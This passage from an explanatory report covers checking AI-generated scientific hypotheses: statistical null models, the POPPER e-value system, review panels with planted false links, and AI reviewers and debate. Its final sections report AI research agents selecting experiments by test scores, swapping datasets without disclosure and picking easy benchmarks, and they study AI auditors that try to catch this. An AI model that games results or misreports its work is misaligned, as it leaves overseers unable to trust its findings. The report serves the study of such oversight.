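A much smaller search would also weaken the result. If Kosmos had considered 13 unrelated genes, there would be about a 5% chance that at least one did as well as CDO1, and about a 50% chance with 178 genes. Nusrat and Nusrat suggest that papers about metabolism and stress may have led Kosmos to CDO1. If it chose the gene from those papers before looking at the correlations, the p-value of 0.0039 needs no adjustment for the number of genes considered. Nusrat and Nusrat published the prompts and Kosmos's reports, which might show how it chose the gene.

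The twelve-gene score ranked patients better than about 98% of random scores, but its hazard ratio was unremarkable. The difference may come from the units. Halving every patient's score leaves the ranking unchanged, but one unit of the new score equals two units of the old one, so a hazard ratio of 2.46 per unit becomes 2.46 squared, or about 6. Nusrat and Nusrat do not mention putting the scores on a common scale. If they didn't use one, many random scores could have had large hazard ratios just because they varied little from patient to patient.

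The concordance index avoids this problem because it depends only on the ranking. But if Kosmos chose the twelve genes by looking at which patients relapsed, the genes should beat random ones in those same patients even if the link is spurious. A fairer null model would repeat the search as well as the final calculation. The reviewer would shuffle the relapse records among the patients, rerun the search, and keep the best score. After many repetitions, the original result would count as strong only if it beat nearly all of these scores. If each run takes hours, this may cost more than collecting new data.

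A comparison with random genes can also be too lenient. Nusrat and Nusrat acknowledge that their null model treats genes as interchangeable, although expression levels of genes in the same pathway tend to rise and fall together. The average expression of twelve correlated genes varies more between patients than that of twelve uncorrelated genes, whose differences partly cancel out. A stricter null model would use random sets whose genes are as strongly correlated with each other as those in the proposed set.

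### Testing on fresh data

Nusrat and Nusrat used the same datasets as Kosmos, so their audit could catch a weak result but could not show that a strong one would hold up in other data. They recommend testing with independent data or an experiment next. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* likewise argues that neither a fluent explanation nor a significant result on one dataset verifies a claim.

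A fresh test of the CDO1 connection would use new breast cancer cell lines. The reviewer would fix the gene, the group of responding genes, the dose and the direction in advance, so that the test makes only one comparison. If the true correlation is 0.70, about 14 new lines would give an 80% chance of a significant result. But a correlation that stood out in a search is usually an overestimate, and with 16 lines the plausible range is about 0.31 to 0.89. If the true correlation is 0.40, the test would need about 47 lines for the same chance, so a moderate effect would still be quite possible after a non-significant result in 14.

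If the correlation with CDO1 reflects the subtype of cancer, it will reappear in any new set of cell lines that mixes subtypes. The test should therefore include enough lines of one subtype to show whether the correlation holds within it. Changing the activity of CDO1 in otherwise identical cells and then irradiating them would be a stronger test, because it would show whether the gene itself affects the response.

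### Automating the tests

*Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) introduces POPPER, a system that designs and runs a series of statistical tests on a hypothesis. It is named after the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued that scientists can refute a hypothesis but never prove it. To test whether a gene regulates a protein, POPPER starts from the assumption that it doesn't and looks for data that contradict this assumption.

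In POPPER, one language-model agent proposes a test, such as whether a gene's activity is correlated with that of related genes. Another model judges whether the test is relevant, and the system discards it if not. Otherwise, a second agent writes and runs the code and reports a p-value. The system combines the results and either accepts the hypothesis or tries another test, up to a fixed limit.

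A researcher who runs up to five independent tests and accepts a hypothesis as soon as one has a p-value below 0.1 will accept about 41% of false hypotheses. POPPER avoids this by converting each p-value into an e-value, a number that can't be negative and that averages at most 1 when there is no effect. The conversion is:

*e* = κ × *p*^(κ − 1), where κ is a fixed number between 0 and 1

The published examples fit κ = 0.5, which gives *e* = 0.5/√*p*. If there is no effect, the p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the average of 0.5/√*p* is exactly 1. A p-value of 0.25 gives an e-value of 1, so larger p-values count against the hypothesis.

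An e-value works like the return on a fair bet. A gambler who starts with one pound and stakes everything on each of a series of fair bets has at most a one-in-ten chance of ever reaching ten pounds, however they decide when to stop. Similarly, POPPER multiplies the e-values and accepts the hypothesis when the product reaches 1/α, where α is the highest false acceptance rate the user will tolerate. With α = 0.1, the product must reach 10. One test with a p-value of 0.0025 is enough, as are three tests with p-values of 0.05 each.

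Huang and colleagues illustrate the method with the hypothesis that the gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2 (IL-2), a protein that helps immune cells multiply. POPPER proposed four tests:

| Test | p-value | e-value | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does ZAP70's protein bind to proteins in the IL-2 pathway? | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Is ZAP70's activity correlated with that of IL-2 pathway genes across tissues? | 0.0088 | 5.33 | 2.67 |
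| Do variants that change ZAP70's activity also affect the IL-2 pathway? | No result | – | 2.67 |
| Are rare ZAP70 variants associated with immune traits related to IL-2? | 0.00047 | 23.1 | 61.5 |

Huang and colleagues write that POPPER records a failed test and moves on, which would give a total of 61.5. The published total is 30.78, which follows if the failed third test counts as 0.5, the e-value for a p-value of 1. Both totals are well above 10, so the hypothesis passes either way. Counting a failed test as 0.5 is more cautious, because skipping failures can bias the total if tests tend to fail when the result would have been unfavourable.

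### What the e-values assume

The guarantee on false acceptances depends on three conditions, which Jin (2025) sets out in the slides *POPPER*. First, each test must follow from the main hypothesis, so that if ZAP70 does not regulate IL-2, there is no real effect for the test to find. Second, each e-value must be valid given the earlier results, which requires the system to analyse the data properly and not reuse it. To help with this, the agent that designs the tests has access to the table and column names but not the values. Third, the decision to stop must depend only on the results so far.

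The second ZAP70 test shows how easily the first condition can fail. ZAP70 is active mainly in certain immune cells, including the T cells that produce IL-2. Tissues with more T cells tend to show more activity in both ZAP70 and many IL-2 pathway genes, so the two would be correlated even if ZAP70 had no effect on IL-2. POPPER's conclusion is still right, since ZAP70 relays the signal that activates T cells. But the same test would also implicate many genes that are active in T cells and do not regulate IL-2.

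In another published run, POPPER correctly supported the hypothesis that the gene GRAP2 regulates IL-2, but it used the same tissue measurements several times. It tested the correlation between the two genes (p = 0.031), whether they are active in the same tissues (p = 0.18), and then the correlation again after adjusting for a gene that is active almost everywhere (p = 0.028). The first and third tests are nearly the same, yet all three e-values were multiplied together, giving about 9.9, just short of acceptance. Counting a single p-value of 0.03 three times would give about 24.

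A language model's training data may also include information about a public dataset, letting the model predict which tests will succeed. Huang and colleagues recommend using data that is unlikely to have been in the model's training set.

### How well POPPER works

Huang and colleagues tested POPPER on 86 published findings from six fields and on hypotheses about which genes regulate the immune proteins IL-2 and interferon gamma. For the gene hypotheses, they took the correct answers from experiments that had switched genes on or off in human T cells. They created false hypotheses by shuffling the columns of the data, which destroys any connection between them. They set α at 0.1, so POPPER should accept at most 10% of the false hypotheses.

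| Method | False accepted: published findings | False accepted: IL-2 | False accepted: interferon gamma | True accepted: published findings | True accepted: IL-2 | True accepted: interferon gamma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPPER | 10.3% | 8.2% | 8.5% | 63.8% | 58.0% | 59.1% |
| POPPER without the relevance check | 13.4% | 34.0% | 30.0% | 61.0% | 89.7% | 71.7% |
| POPPER with p-values combined by Fisher's method | 31.1% | 26.4% | 17.3% | 74.1% | 80.0% | 65.0% |

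With the full system, the false acceptance rates were close to or below the limit. They were much higher when the researchers removed the relevance check or replaced the e-values with Fisher's method, a standard way to combine p-values. The relevance check was especially important for the gene hypotheses, where irrelevant tests could easily produce significant results.

These rates apply only to patterns that arise by chance, because shuffling a column destroys correlations from a shared cause as well as those from a real effect. The experiment therefore doesn't show how often POPPER would accept a gene that is correlated with IL-2 only because both are active in T cells. POPPER's false acceptance rate on plausible links from an AI system could be considerably higher.

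Even with the measured rates, if 5% of hypotheses about IL-2 were true, only about 27% of those POPPER accepted would be true. That is more than twice the 12% for the imaginary reviewer in the first section, but still too low to justify believing an accepted hypothesis without further evidence.

The results also depended heavily on the language model. For IL-2, the small model Claude 3.5 Haiku accepted 78% of the false hypotheses, while OpenAI's o1 accepted 3% of the false ones but only 34% of the true ones. All these models date from 2024. Newer ones may write better tests, but a user would need to measure the error rates again for each.

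Nine computational biologists and bioinformaticians did the same task by hand on nine true and nine false hypotheses about IL-2, with two hypotheses per person. They could look up statistical methods and code but not the hypothesis itself. The experts and POPPER each accepted six of the nine true hypotheses. The experts accepted one of the nine false hypotheses (11.1%), and POPPER accepted two (22.2%). POPPER was almost ten times as fast.

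The comparison is too small to show that they are equally accurate. If someone accepts one of nine false hypotheses, their underlying rate of accepting false hypotheses could plausibly be anywhere from below 1% to about 48%. The comparison also doesn't measure how well experts vet a link before it is tested, because the experts had the data and could run as many tests as they wanted.

Huang and colleagues examined 128 of POPPER's failures and found only one in which the system had invented something. The most common error, in 36% of cases, was misinterpreting a p-value. In another 28%, the system chose tests that could not properly address the hypothesis, and in 17% it used tests that did not follow from the hypothesis.

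In one false acceptance, POPPER proposed a reasonable test of whether variants near the gene RAB39A are associated with immune traits related to IL-2. But the code looked only at variants that affect RAB39A's own activity in neutrophils, a type of white blood cell. The resulting very small p-value was evidence that the variants affect RAB39A, but not that RAB39A affects IL-2. The error wasn't apparent from the description of the test, so a reviewer would have had to read the code to find it.

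## How to run a review and measure its errors

Checking one link thoroughly can take days, so a group with hundreds of candidates needs a quicker review to choose which ones to check that thoroughly, and it needs to know how often the quick review is wrong. A few reviewers and a coordinator who doesn't vote can run the review and measure its errors.

### Setting up the panel

The coordinator first hides where each link came from, including the name of the AI system, along with the system's ranking of the link and any earlier reviewer's opinion. Similarly, in some firearms cases at the Houston Forensic Science Center, a second examiner repeats the analysis without seeing the first examiner's notes or conclusion, as Hundl, Neuman and colleagues (2019) describe in *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory*.

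Hiding the source from reviewers removes useful information, because some sources are right much more often than others, but the coordinator can add it back afterwards. Suppose the coordinator tells reviewers to assume that 5% of the links are true, and they give one link a probability of 14%. They have roughly tripled its odds, from 1:19 to 3:19. The coordinator can then triple the odds implied by the source's track record, which gives a probability of 43% if 20% of its earlier proposals were true, and 3% if only 1% were.

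The coordinator then puts every link into the same format, such as one sentence for the claim and up to five short statements of evidence, each with its source. This matters for both human and AI reviewers. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) notes that AI judges tend to favour text for its position, its length or its resemblance to their own writing. In a pilot for that work, an AI judge treated a citation as a sign that an idea was unoriginal. Letting a judge search the literature didn't solve the problem, because some claims were too general to match any earlier paper and so went unchallenged. The format should therefore keep details such as doses, species and sample sizes. If a language model does the rewriting, someone should check that it hasn't changed a number or the direction of an effect.

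Each reviewer next writes down a probability without talking to the others. The reviewers then discuss the links on which they disagree, and each may revise the estimate. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) used this order to have AI safety researchers score research proposals. Four researchers scored each set alone, discussed it in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussion, a researcher's preference between two proposals agreed with the preferences of the other pair about 53% of the time. Afterwards, agreement was 68% for preferences held with strong confidence. Some disagreements had arisen because one person misread a proposal. The increase reflects both the discussion and the restriction to confident preferences, and the study measured agreement, not whether the preferred proposals would work.

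Discussion can also make a panel worse. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, found that in panels of similar judges, judges in a correct minority gave up their answer more often than judges in an incorrect minority corrected theirs. The coordinator should therefore keep the estimates reviewers made before the discussion. If four reviewers give a link about 5% and the fifth gives it 40%, the fifth may know something that a later consensus would hide.

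Reviewers who reject a link should have to choose a reason, such as a contradicted source, a likely shared cause, an effect that is already known, or a test that costs too much. Only the first two are reasons to think the link is false. But if only rejections need a reason, busy reviewers may accept links to save time, so reviewers who accept a link should name the evidence that persuaded them most.

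Finally, the coordinator returns test results to the reviewers. In the trust experiments described earlier, feedback made students much more sceptical of a bad adviser. The Brier score is a simple way to grade reviewers' estimates. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a true link as 1 and a false one as 0. If 5% of links are true, someone who always answers 5% will average 0.0475, so a reviewer must score lower than that to show skill. The laboratory should also test a random sample of rejected links, or reviewers will learn only about the links they accepted.

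### Building planted false links

Test results may take months. In the meantime, the coordinator can estimate the false acceptance rate with planted false links, which are links known to be false and mixed unannounced with the real candidates. There are several ways to make them:

- **Reverse the direction.** Take a well-replicated finding that a drug lowers the level of a protein and claim that the drug raises it.
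- **Swap an entity.** Replace a drug or gene in a true link with a similar one that a large study found to have no effect.
- **Use a random pair.** Choose a drug and a disease at random and have the AI system write its usual rationale for them. A few random pairs may turn out to be true, but probably too few to matter.

These links mostly test whether reviewers notice a false claim or a faulty inference. To test whether they notice a generic signal, the coordinator can plant a random set of genes that happens to predict survival, with a rationale for choosing them. The correlation would be real, as it was for most of the random breast cancer signatures, but the genes would have no special connection to the disease.

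Reviewers should be able to reject a planted link because it is false, but not because it looks planted. Airports have had trouble with this distinction. Many use software that adds stored images of guns, knives or bombs to X-ray images of real luggage. A screener who spots one learns immediately that it was planted, as *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* explains. At many airports, screeners who find too few must retrain and pass a test before returning to work.

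In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 of these images. About 34% looked unrealistic in some way. In some, the object seemed to pass through another item. In others, it lay where no attacker would hide it, as when a gun sat on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65% of images with the object added to loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those with it added to a bag. Screeners who learn to spot such flaws could score well without getting better at finding weapons.

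A planted link might stand out because its rationale is shorter than the others or cites older papers. The coordinator can check whether a simple program can separate planted from real links by length, number of citations and similar features. If it can, the planted links need more work. Reviewers can also flag links they suspect are planted, so that the coordinator can see how much the results depend on those links.

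The Houston laboratory works hard to disguise its test cases as real ones. Its staff studied the packaging, offence types and wording of real requests before creating test cases. They invent names and addresses, obtain case numbers from the police records system and submit the evidence through the police property room. From 2015 to 2018 they submitted 973 cases. Analysts had completed 901 of these and recognized only 51 as tests. Hundl and colleagues also cite a 1977 study in which laboratories made more errors on disguised samples than on samples they knew were tests. *Blind testing in firearms* warns that openly announced tests may inflate accuracy.

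The laboratory also keeps invented evidence from spreading. For example, it designs its fingerprint cases so that examiners search only a local database, and the false records never reach state or national ones. A coordinator should similarly have someone outside the panel keep the list of planted links and remove them before the results reach a laboratory or a shared database.

The most mathematical precedent comes from proteomics, the large-scale study of proteins. To identify the proteins in a sample, researchers break them into fragments and use software to match the fragments' measurements to a database of known sequences. They add one decoy to the database for each real sequence, usually a real sequence written backwards. Any match to a decoy must be wrong. If 1,000 matches to real sequences and 10 matches to decoys pass the software's threshold, about 10 of the 1,000 are probably wrong.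 This works because an incorrect match is about as likely to involve a decoy as a real sequence. With hypothesis reviews, though, nobody can guarantee that reviewers are as likely to accept a planted spurious link as a naturally occurring one.

### What 18 acceptances out of 60 mean

Suppose the coordinator plants 60 false links and a reviewer accepts 18 of them, or 30%. Another 60 links would probably give a slightly different figure. For an observed share *p* from *n* links, a common formula for the 95% confidence interval is:

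(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), where *z* = 1.96

With *p* = 0.30 and *n* = 60, the interval runs from about 20% to 43%. If 5% of the real candidates are true and the reviewer accepts 80% of those, the positive predictive value is 12% at the central estimate, 17% at the lower end of the interval and 9% at the upper end. Under these assumptions, most accepted links are false across the whole interval, but the test can't rank reviewers precisely. If one reviewer's underlying rate were 30% and another's 15%, testing each with 60 planted links would detect the difference only about half the time. Narrowing the interval to about five percentage points either side would take roughly 320 planted links.

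In principle, planted links can also be used to estimate the base rate. If reviewers accept a share *A* of the real candidates, a share *t* of true links and a share *f* of false ones, the base rate is (*A* − *f*) / (*t* − *f*). With *A* = 32.5%, *t* = 80% and *f* = 30%, it is 5%. But if *f* is really 20%, the base rate is 21%, and if *f* is 32.5% or more, the formula gives zero or a negative number. Because the result is so sensitive to *f*, sixty planted links are far too few to estimate the base rate this way.

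The calculation also needs a value for *t*, which the coordinator can estimate by planting true links, such as confirmed results that nobody has published yet. Planting them also makes true links less rare, which helps because reviewers who discover that nearly everything is false may start to reject nearly everything. Riz à Porta and colleagues note a similar effect in screeners, who miss more threats when threats are rare because they become less ready to report one.

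More planted links will not help if they differ from the spurious links that an AI system naturally produces. In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) took 100 research proposals that expert reviewers had considered sound and replaced the datasets and measures with ones from an unrelated field. GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%. A test based only on these planted flaws would have put the model's false acceptance rate at 1%, but it approved about 35% of proposals that the experts had considered unsound for ordinary reasons.

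The 30% is therefore the reviewer's false acceptance rate for links like the planted ones. If none of the planted links reflected a shared cause, it would be a poor estimate of the rate for links that do. Once enough real candidates have failed in the laboratory, the coordinator can check what share of them the reviewer had accepted. If the reviewer accepted 30% of the planted links but 60% of the randomly sampled real candidates that later failed, the planted links were too easy to reject.

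### When a link deserves a test

A reviewer has to decide how probable a link must be to pass. Since a test is worth running when the probability of truth times the value of a true finding exceeds the cost, the lowest acceptable probability is the cost divided by the value. The sums in this table are invented:

| Test | Cost | Value of a true finding | Lowest acceptable probability |
|---|---|---|---|
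| Reanalysis of public data | $500 | $100,000 | 0.5% |
| Experiment in cells | $2,000 | $100,000 | 2% |
| Animal study | $150,000 | $1 million | 15% |
| Clinical trial | $20 million | $50 million | 40% |

About 12% of the links that the imaginary reviewer in the first section accepted were true, compared with 1.5% of the rejected ones (10 of 675). This review is useful for the cell experiment, because the accepted links are on average worth testing and the rejected ones are not. For the reanalysis, even the rejected links are worth testing, so the laboratory can skip the review. For the animal study, neither group is worth testing this way, and the laboratory needs a cheaper test first. The rule should apply to each link separately where possible, since a list that averages 12% may include links with only a 1% chance of being true.

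The case for leniency is strong when tests are cheap. In the cell experiment, testing a false link wastes $2,000, while rejecting a true one loses $98,000, the link's value minus the cost of the test. A reviewer could pass up to 49 false links for each additional true one without losing money overall.

Reviewers should be strict when a test is slow or risky. An animal study may occupy a laboratory for a year, and reviewers should count the other work the laboratory could have done in that time. In a clinical trial, patients may suffer side effects from a drug that can't help them, or miss the chance to join a better trial. Money can't fully measure these harms, so reviewers of clinical proposals also need ethical limits that hold however large the potential benefit is.

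Tests also make mistakes. Suppose a test detects a share *s* of true links and gives a false positive for a share α of spurious ones. If *C* is the cost of the test, *V* is the value of a true finding and *H* is the harm done by believing a false one, the test is worth running when the probability exceeds:

(*C* + α*H*) / (*sV* + α*H*)

If the cell experiment detects 80% of true links, gives a false positive for 5% of spurious ones, and each false positive wastes $50,000 of work, the lowest acceptable probability rises from 2% to about 5.5%.

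### How well AI systems review

AI reviewers could vet a long list in minutes, but in their usual mode they are too lenient. In May 2026, Ho and colleagues tested 12 language models on 1,099 proposals. They had reconstructed the proposals from papers submitted to a machine learning conference, leaving out the results. The task was to judge whether the planned experiments could properly test the hypothesis. The conference's reviewers had rated 641 of the papers clearly sound and the other 458 clearly unsound.

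With ordinary instructions, the models approved an average of 91.8% of the sound proposals and 74.0% of the unsound ones. When Ho and colleagues told the models to reject anything that was not clearly strong, approval of unsound proposals fell to 19.9%, but approval of sound ones also fell, to 36.2%. GPT-5.4 rejected every proposal under these strict instructions. Overall, the models became stricter but not much better at telling the two groups apart. If only 5% of proposals were sound, about 6% of those approved would be sound under the ordinary instructions and about 9% under the strict ones.

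The conference reviewers had seen the results, so their ratings may partly reflect how the experiments turned out. But the models were also more lenient than 12 machine learning researchers who judged 327 of the proposals without the results. The models approved 64.8% of those that the researchers considered unsound. Sometimes a model identified a serious gap, such as a proposal promising efficiency without measuring it, and approved the proposal anyway. An AI reviewer's objections may therefore be more useful than its verdict.

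Models can also rank biological hypotheses without estimating their probabilities accurately. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) gave models hypotheses such as "this drug lowers the activity of this gene in this cell line", along with results from up to 16 related experiments. Half of the hypotheses were supported by a direct experiment that the models did not see. Given one supported and one unsupported hypothesis, Claude Opus 5 would rank the supported one higher about 75% of the time. But its stated probabilities were generally too low, and its Brier score was no better than if it had always answered 50%.

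That is a serious flaw when the decision depends on a threshold such as 2% or 15%. Training can largely correct it. Igoe and colleagues trained a smaller open model on the outcomes, and one version ranked pairs correctly 82% of the time and gave much better probabilities. A reviewer with this ability who accepted 80% of true links would still accept about 33% of spurious ones, by the earlier signal detection calculation. When the researchers trained the model on two areas of biology and tested it on a third, its probabilities stayed reasonable but it lost much of its ability to rank hypotheses.

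A user would also have to adjust for the base rate. Half of the hypotheses in the benchmark were supported, so a probability of 80% reflects evidence that favors the hypothesis by 4:1. If only 5% of a laboratory's candidates are true, the same evidence gives odds of 4:19, or a probability of about 17%.

Training on outcomes has similar strengths and limits in AI research. A 2025 study had already found that such training helps models predict which of two methods will work better. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, trained a small model on about 10,600 pairs of ideas from public leaderboards. An answer counted as correct only if the model picked the better idea in both orders, so guessing would score 25%. The trained model scored 77.1%, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5, but on problems outside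 language processing it scored about 46%, the same as GPT-5.

The reasons such a model gives may have little to do with its accuracy. The researchers trained one version to explain its choices. It scored 71%, but often justified a choice by calling an idea "more recent", although the descriptions contained no dates. All the ideas came from leaderboards, which leave out most failures. Mule and colleagues have not yet shown how well the model filters a list of new AI-generated ideas.

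### Letting AI choose the experiments

AI systems do better when they can run experiments and learn from the results. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested 20 models on eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as choosing training data. Each model designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI agent wrote and ran the code. The researchers also had 24 human experts work under the same conditions, at least two per problem, and compared the models with the best attempt on each.

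The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), meaning it needed less than half as much computing time to reach the same result. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. The efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

This suggests that a laboratory with a backlog of links could use AI to choose informative tests. But the problems in TasteVal had fast, clear scores, and the models could try one idea after another. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four problems, the two models they tested became roughly half as efficient, although with so few problems the drop could be due to chance. In biology, where a single result may take months, a model would have far fewer opportunities to correct a bad choice.

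The models were also worse than the experts at deciding whether a result was significant. The strongest human experts first measured how much the score varied when they repeated the same run, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Another leading model, Claude Fable 5.1, rarely repeated a run. A laboratory could let an AI system choose the next experiment but decide in advance how many times the system must repeat it and how large an effect must be to count.

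### Adding an opponent

A reviewer who reads a rationale sees only one side of the argument. Researchers have tested whether it helps to have a second AI system argue against the first. Carro and colleagues showed people two statements about an unfamiliar topic, such as the history of supersonic aircraft, and asked which was true. After two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite answers, the share of people who were right rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. It didn't improve when a single AI adviser argued for an assigned answer. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found that debate was also more reliable than a single adviser when the judges were AI systems. The single adviser helped them more when it was right but misled them badly when it was wrong.

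People were still wrong about 42% of the time after the debate. They were not experts, and every question had an answer that a debater could know. But a debater who argues against a new hypothesis may have no evidence to cite. Debate also gave mixed results when weaker AI models were the judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance.

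In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when a critic helps a judge. One model solved a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. In three of five combinations of models, the critic reduced the false acceptance rate by 7 to 10 percentage points compared with hearing only from the model that wrote the solution. In the other two, it made no clear difference. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarizing them.

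A single critique worked about as well as a longer debate, so a panel could add one with little extra work. The critic would write the strongest specific objection to each link, and a reviewer would have to check it before voting. If this cut the false acceptance rate from 30% to 21% without changing the acceptance rate for true links, the positive predictive value at a base rate of 5% would rise from 12% to about 17%. But the experiments used problems whose answers a computer can verify, and an objection to a biological link is often much harder to check.

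### When the reviewer shares the generator's errors

An AI reviewer may miss an error because it would have made the same one. If many papers overstate a gene's role in a disease, a model trained on them may propose a link based on that role, and another model trained on the same papers will rate the link as plausible. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the one third expected by chance. This agreement was higher between models from the same company and between more accurate models, even those from different companies.

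Agreement between several AI reviewers is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, express this as an effective number of judges:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

Here *n* is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Hossain and colleagues made ten judges by giving five small open models two styles of instruction each, then asked them to choose the better of two chatbot answers. The judges' errors had a correlation of about 0.21, so the ten provided about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6-Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were much more accurate, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three counted as only 1.4 independent judges. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models shared errors even with a different kind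 of automated judge.

The same formula applies to reviewers. If five of them judge the same 12 planted links and their errors have a correlation of 0.2, their 60 judgements carry about as much information as 33 independent ones. The confidence interval calculated earlier would be too narrow.

To test for shared errors, a coordinator needs a set of links with known answers, including real candidates that have failed in the laboratory. The AI system that generates hypotheses and the proposed reviewer each judge all of them separately. The coordinator then checks whether the reviewer is more likely to accept a false link if the generator also believes it. Suppose the results for 100 false links are as follows:

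| | Links | Accepted by the reviewer | False acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator believes the link | 40 | 24 | 60% |
| Generator doubts the link | 60 | 6 | 10% |
| All | 100 | 30 | 30% |

The overall rate of 30% would be misleading, because a generator normally submits only the links it rates as true. For those links, the reviewer's false acceptance rate is 60%, so the positive predictive value at a base rate of 5% is about 7% instead of 12%. Some overlap between the generator's errors and the reviewer's is normal, since certain false links would fool almost anyone. The coordinator should therefore run the same test with human reviewers and with models from other companies, and choose reviewers who reject more of the false links that the generator rates as true.

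Using more varied models may help, but not always. When Hossain and colleagues combined six leading models with five small open ones, the effective number of judges rose from 1.9 to 3.8 on one dataset. But the majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less than the 93.3% for GPT-5.6-Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 alone. On a second dataset, the mixed group did better, with 71.3% against 68.0%. Unlike a vote among models, a check against data, such as a comparison with random genes, gives a result that doesn't depend on what any model has read, provided that the code is correct.

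## How to oversee research that AI carries out from start to finish

A reviewer who sees a proposed connection before it has been tested can ask for a test. But when a single AI system proposes a hypothesis, tests it, chooses which results to keep and writes the paper, the hypothesis has usually passed a test by the time the overseer sees it. The overseer then has to find out how many other tests the system ran.

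A single AI-generated paper can involve a lot of selection. In *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026) describe The AI Scientist, which generates ideas for machine learning research and discards those that resemble published work too closely. It then runs experiments in four stages, starting each new stage from the best result of the last. In 2025 the team submitted three of the system's papers to a conference workshop that accepts about 70% of submissions, and one scored high enough for acceptance. People had picked out the most promising outputs at every stage, so the one-in-three result doesn't measure how often the system succeeds on its own.

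### Four ways to reach a misleading result

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) checked two systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, for four failures: choosing easy benchmarks (standard datasets for comparing methods), letting test data leak into training, reporting only the more flattering measure of performance, and running many experiments and selecting the one with the best test score.

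The researchers invented a problem that the underlying language models could not have seen online. Each item is a row of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule determines whether it is labelled "accept" or "reject". A rule might require exactly three triangles and a red shape in fourth place. The systems had to develop programs that learn the rule from examples.

To test for the first failure, the researchers gave each system 20 datasets of varying difficulty, with meaningless names, and asked it to choose four. In some runs they also included the best existing score on each dataset, which was higher for easier datasets. Agent Laboratory chose the first four on the list 82% of the time, even though the order changed with every run. The AI Scientist v2 took 47% of its choices from the easiest of five difficulty levels when it had the scores, and 18% when it didn't.

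To detect leakage, the researchers flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels, so that even a program that had learned the rule perfectly would score only 80% or 70%. They found no sign that either system had trained on the test data. But The AI Scientist v2 exceeded the limit in five of 20 runs and scored 100% in three of them. It had often used only part of the data or created a new dataset, and its papers did not always mention this. Agent Laboratory made similar substitutions in two of its 20 runs and disclosed neither.

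To test for the third failure, the researchers offered the systems two equally valid measures of accuracy and corrupted the labels so that one gave a worse result. Neither system consistently reported the one with the better result. When the instructions listed the shape-based measure first, Agent Laboratory reported only that measure in all 20 runs, including the ten in which it gave the worse result. The AI Scientist v2 replaced both measures with others in 16 of 40 runs.

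The evidence was strongest for selection among finished experiments. Researchers normally choose between methods by their performance on validation data and save the test data for one final check. Both systems have a component that compares experiments and selects one to develop or report. Luo and colleagues gave this component five experiments from each of 20 projects, first with the real test scores and then with those scores reversed, so that the best experiment on the training and validation data had the worst test score. A component that ignored test scores would have made the same choices both times.

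| Experiment selected | Real test scores | Reversed test scores |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory: best on training and validation data | 78.5% | 43.5% |
| Agent Laboratory: worst on training and validation data | 1.0% | 10.0% |
| The AI Scientist v2: best on training and validation data | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| The AI Scientist v2: worst on training and validation data | 0.0% | 49.0% |

Both systems used the test scores to select experiments, so the score in the final paper is the highest of several and probably too high. These two systems ran on models from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may behave differently. An overseer who looked only for deliberate deception would have missed many of the problems, because they were shortcuts or arbitrary choices.

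### What logs and code add

Luo and colleagues then tested whether an AI auditor based on Gemini 2.5 Flash could find the four failures. For each failure, they assembled 200 projects, half of which contained it. The auditor judged each project from its paper alone, and also with the system's logs and code.

| Failure | Accuracy with the paper alone | Accuracy with logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark choice | 57.5% | 72.5% |
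| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Metric misuse | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Selection after the fact | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| All | 51.4% | 74.0% |

Guessing would give 50%, so the paper alone was almost useless. With the logs and code, the auditor flagged 78% of the flawed projects, but also 30% of the sound ones. If 10% of projects were flawed, only about 22% of those it flagged would have a flaw, as would about 3% of those it cleared. Such an auditor could help people decide which projects to examine first, but its verdict alone would not justify rejecting a paper.

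The auditor also had instructions describing each failure, and an unfamiliar flaw might be harder to spot. The researchers had inserted some of the flaws by hand, including data leakage, and edited the logs to match. Flaws that arise naturally may be harder to trace, but a newer model or a human expert might find more of them.

### Rules for a complete run

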